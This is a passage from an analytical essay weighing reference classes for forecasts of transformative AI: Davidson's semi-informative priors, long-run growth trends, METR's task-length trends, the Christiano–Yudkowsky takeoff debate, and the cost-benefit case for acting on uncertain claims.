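Karnofsky also argues that forecasts of transformative AI would deserve attention even if bold forecasts had only a mediocre record. Suppose a reader can't tell whether the AI forecasts are more like Asimov's difficult predictions, of which 48% came true, or Heinlein's, of which 6% did. Weighting the two equally gives the forecasts a 27% chance of coming true, which is far too high to ignore. Karnofsky thinks they deserve more trust than that, since the novelists guessed off the cuff while Open Philanthropy's staff spent thousands of hours on their reports.

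But the writers' difficult predictions included reading documents on a phone screen, which is a much smaller change than a new industrial revolution. Effort also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Cotra's careful model got progress in algorithms badly wrong, though the mistake made its forecast too cautious.

### What does decades of failure show about AI?

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated when AGI might arrive using little more than how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't succeeded.

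The method comes from a puzzle about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that Davidson treats AI development as a series of trials, each of which may succeed. Nobody knows the chance of success per trial, but each failure is evidence that it is low.

In a simple version, each year is one trial. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *k*, and *n* years have failed, then the chance of success in the next year is

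1 ÷ (*k* + *n*)

The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

*m* ÷ (*k* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson counts from 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI, so 65 years had passed without success by the end of 2020. The table shows the simple version's results for different first-year chances of success, with Davidson's own estimates in the last row.

| Chance of success in the first year | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2060 | AGI by 2100 |
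|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% | 38% | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 20% | 33% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Davidson's best guess (and range) | 8% (1–18%) | 13% (3–25%) | 20% (5–35%) |

If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, 65 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 365, so "people have been trying for decades" is a weak objection. Davidson's figure for 2036 is higher than the simple version's because he also counted researchers' time and computing power. Both have grown so fast that the next few decades will contain much of the total effort ever made. On those measures, it barely matters whether we start counting in 1956 or 10,000 years ago.

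The approach is weakest in its assumption about the first trial. One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* thought the whole approach useless, because no clear first trial exists and its chance of success can't determine the chances of later ones. In the table, changing the first trial's assumed chance of success moves the 2036 estimate from 1% to 20%.

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that the same method should work for other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. A good test would be to list technologies that people were already trying to build in, say, 1950, apply the method to them, and count how many had arrived by 2000. The count would show which first-year chance fits best.

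Davidson's estimates are lower than Karnofsky's, but moderate evidence would close the gap. A likelihood ratio of about 1.3 would raise Davidson's 8% by 2036 to Karnofsky's 10%, and a ratio of about 7 would raise Davidson's 13% by 2060 to Karnofsky's 50%.

### Which growth trend is normal?

A sceptic can also point out that world output has grown by a few percent a year for 200 years, while transformative AI might imply "explosive" growth of more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy would double every 2.6 years.

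Karnofsky answers that growth looks steady only over the last two centuries. Over thousands of years it has mostly sped up, and a trend that speeds up can reach extreme values quickly. If each doubling of the economy takes half as long as the one before (100 years, then 50, then 25), any number of doublings fits within 200 years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an Open Philanthropy report, extended the long-run pattern in a similar way and projected that growth would explode between 2043 and 2065.

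This is a weak forecast, and its author meant it only to make an upswing more plausible. The model doesn't fully explain the industrial revolution. It also doesn't allow for richer people having fewer children, which could slow growth unless machines replace workers. Economists still dispute whether the old data show steady acceleration or just several periods with different growth rates. Another Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible.

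Still, which forecast counts as bold depends on how far back you look. Growth of 30% a year would depart sharply from the trend since 1800, but a reader who takes the longer trend as normal could call another century of 3% growth a sharp departure too.

### How much is a measured trend worth?

The strongest reason to put AI in a separate group is that researchers can measure its progress. METR tracks the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to the AI Futures Project, in early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about 11 doublings, or about 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one.

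The forecast also depends on how long a task AI must be able to complete before coding is fully automated, and no data determines that threshold. In the same update, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of it from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If the task length AI can handle doubles every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The November 2026 estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress also looks less precise on closer inspection. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the total acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold, well short of the 1.7-fold that led Lifland and colleagues to expect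 AI researchers better than the best humans in 2027. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a date, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

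Narayanan's more basic objection is that a rising trend in the share of research tasks AI performs isn't a trend in how fast research advances, and faster research needn't produce an intelligence explosion, so each step needs its own evidence. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, similarly accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but doubts that this will lead to a sudden takeoff. Ramez Naam predicted the solar boom long before most people, yet he makes a sceptic's case in Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, so a forecaster who extended one steep trend can still doubt that another will continue.

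Measured trends therefore justify reducing the discount on claims about what AI will be able to do soon, but they justify a smaller reduction for claims about the economy, which depend on steps that nobody has measured as well.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on when trends apply

People who expect AI to transform the world also disagree about which past cases to learn from. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued about this at length in 2021.

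Christiano expects fast but continuous change. He reasons that because many people are trying to build useful AI, somebody should have built a slightly worse system with a slightly smaller effect before any system has an enormous effect. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he therefore forecast that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even this "slow" version would be the fastest growth in history.

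Yudkowsky thinks we can learn little from past economic trends about a new kind of mind. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees', yet humans built cities and went to the Moon. He also argues that it is much easier to find a smooth trend afterwards than to know beforehand which trend will hold. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't optimizing for technology, whereas AI companies are trying hard to produce useful AI, so they are less likely to miss a large improvement.

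AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps gives each of them some support. Jumps were much more common in features few people cared about, as Christiano's argument implies. But nuclear weapons were a jump in something armies cared about a great deal, and aeroplanes had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also both forecast whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI did reach that standard, which is mild evidence for Yudkowsky because he gave the result at least twice the probability. It is also a reminder that people who expect smooth trends can still be wrong about how steep they are.

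### How the reference class changes the answer

The table applies five reference classes to the claim that AI will transform the economy by about 2060. The classes correspond to slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough.

| Reference class | What happened in it | Chance it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All centuries of human history | Few can be the most important | 0.1% or less |
| Years spent trying to build AGI | All had failed by 2020 | 13% |
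| General-purpose technologies | See below | 20–33% |
| Difficult predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 25 of 62 came true | 40% |
| Recent forecasts of AI test scores | Too low in 2022, about right in 2025 | 50%, Karnofsky's figure with no discount |

General-purpose technologies are ones that many industries can use. For a list of them, the sunrise method adds one to the number of successes and divides by the number of cases plus two. If we count electricity, computers and the internet, and judge that none changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, the answer is 1 in 5. If we add steam power and count it as a success, the answer is 2 in 6. With so few cases, one decision about what to include moves the answer by 13 percentage points. The method also starts from 50% when there are no cases, which keeps the answer high for short lists.

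This class also supports Narayanan and Kapoor on timing, because even the technologies that changed a great deal took decades to do so. So a reader who uses this class should probably discount early dates much more than late ones.

None of the five classes is clearly the right one, and a reader who picks one to fit an existing belief will learn nothing from it. Giving several classes some weight helps guard against this. A reader who gives 90% of the weight to the history of centuries and only 10% to Davidson's class still gets an estimate of about 1.4%. To stay below 1%, a reader would have to be almost certain that every class except the first is irrelevant.

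### Can a claim be unlikely and still matter?

A claim can still be worth acting on after its probability is discounted. Suppose AI transforming the economy would cause a $100 billion loss, and a government could halve that loss by spending $1 billion on preparations. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of transformation is above 2%. The government should still prepare if it discounts a 10% forecast to 5%, but not if it discounts it to 1%.

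If the same protection cost $10 billion, the chance would have to exceed 20% to justify buying it, so cutting a forecast from 50% to 10% would reverse the decision. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, which would be far more expensive than most preparations. The size of the discount therefore matters a great deal for their proposal and very little for cheap ones, such as better measurement of AI progress.

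Tyler Cowen, who challenged futurists to show their record, instead responds to uncertainty by recommending "radical agnosticism" in The Free Press' *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Under this view, every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he wrote that most Americans alive had never seen truly radical technological change, but that AI would bring it. He thinks nobody can foresee the results, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press.

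Uncertainty about the future is a good reason to doubt a detailed story, but it doesn't make the general danger small. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing what will happen is no reason to think things will be fine. If a thousand mutually exclusive bad scenarios each have a 0.01% chance, there is a 10% chance that one of them happens.

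Appeals to high stakes can also be abused. Karnofsky admits that people throughout history have claimed that their cause was hugely important, and that most of them must have been wrong. If large enough stakes could make up for any low probability, the most extreme claims would always take priority. High stakes also don't make a claim more likely to be true, so a reader should estimate its probability first, then ask what would be worth doing at that probability.

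Some measures are worth taking under either side's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make society more resilient however AI develops, and they think agreeing on such policies matters more than agreeing on forecasts.
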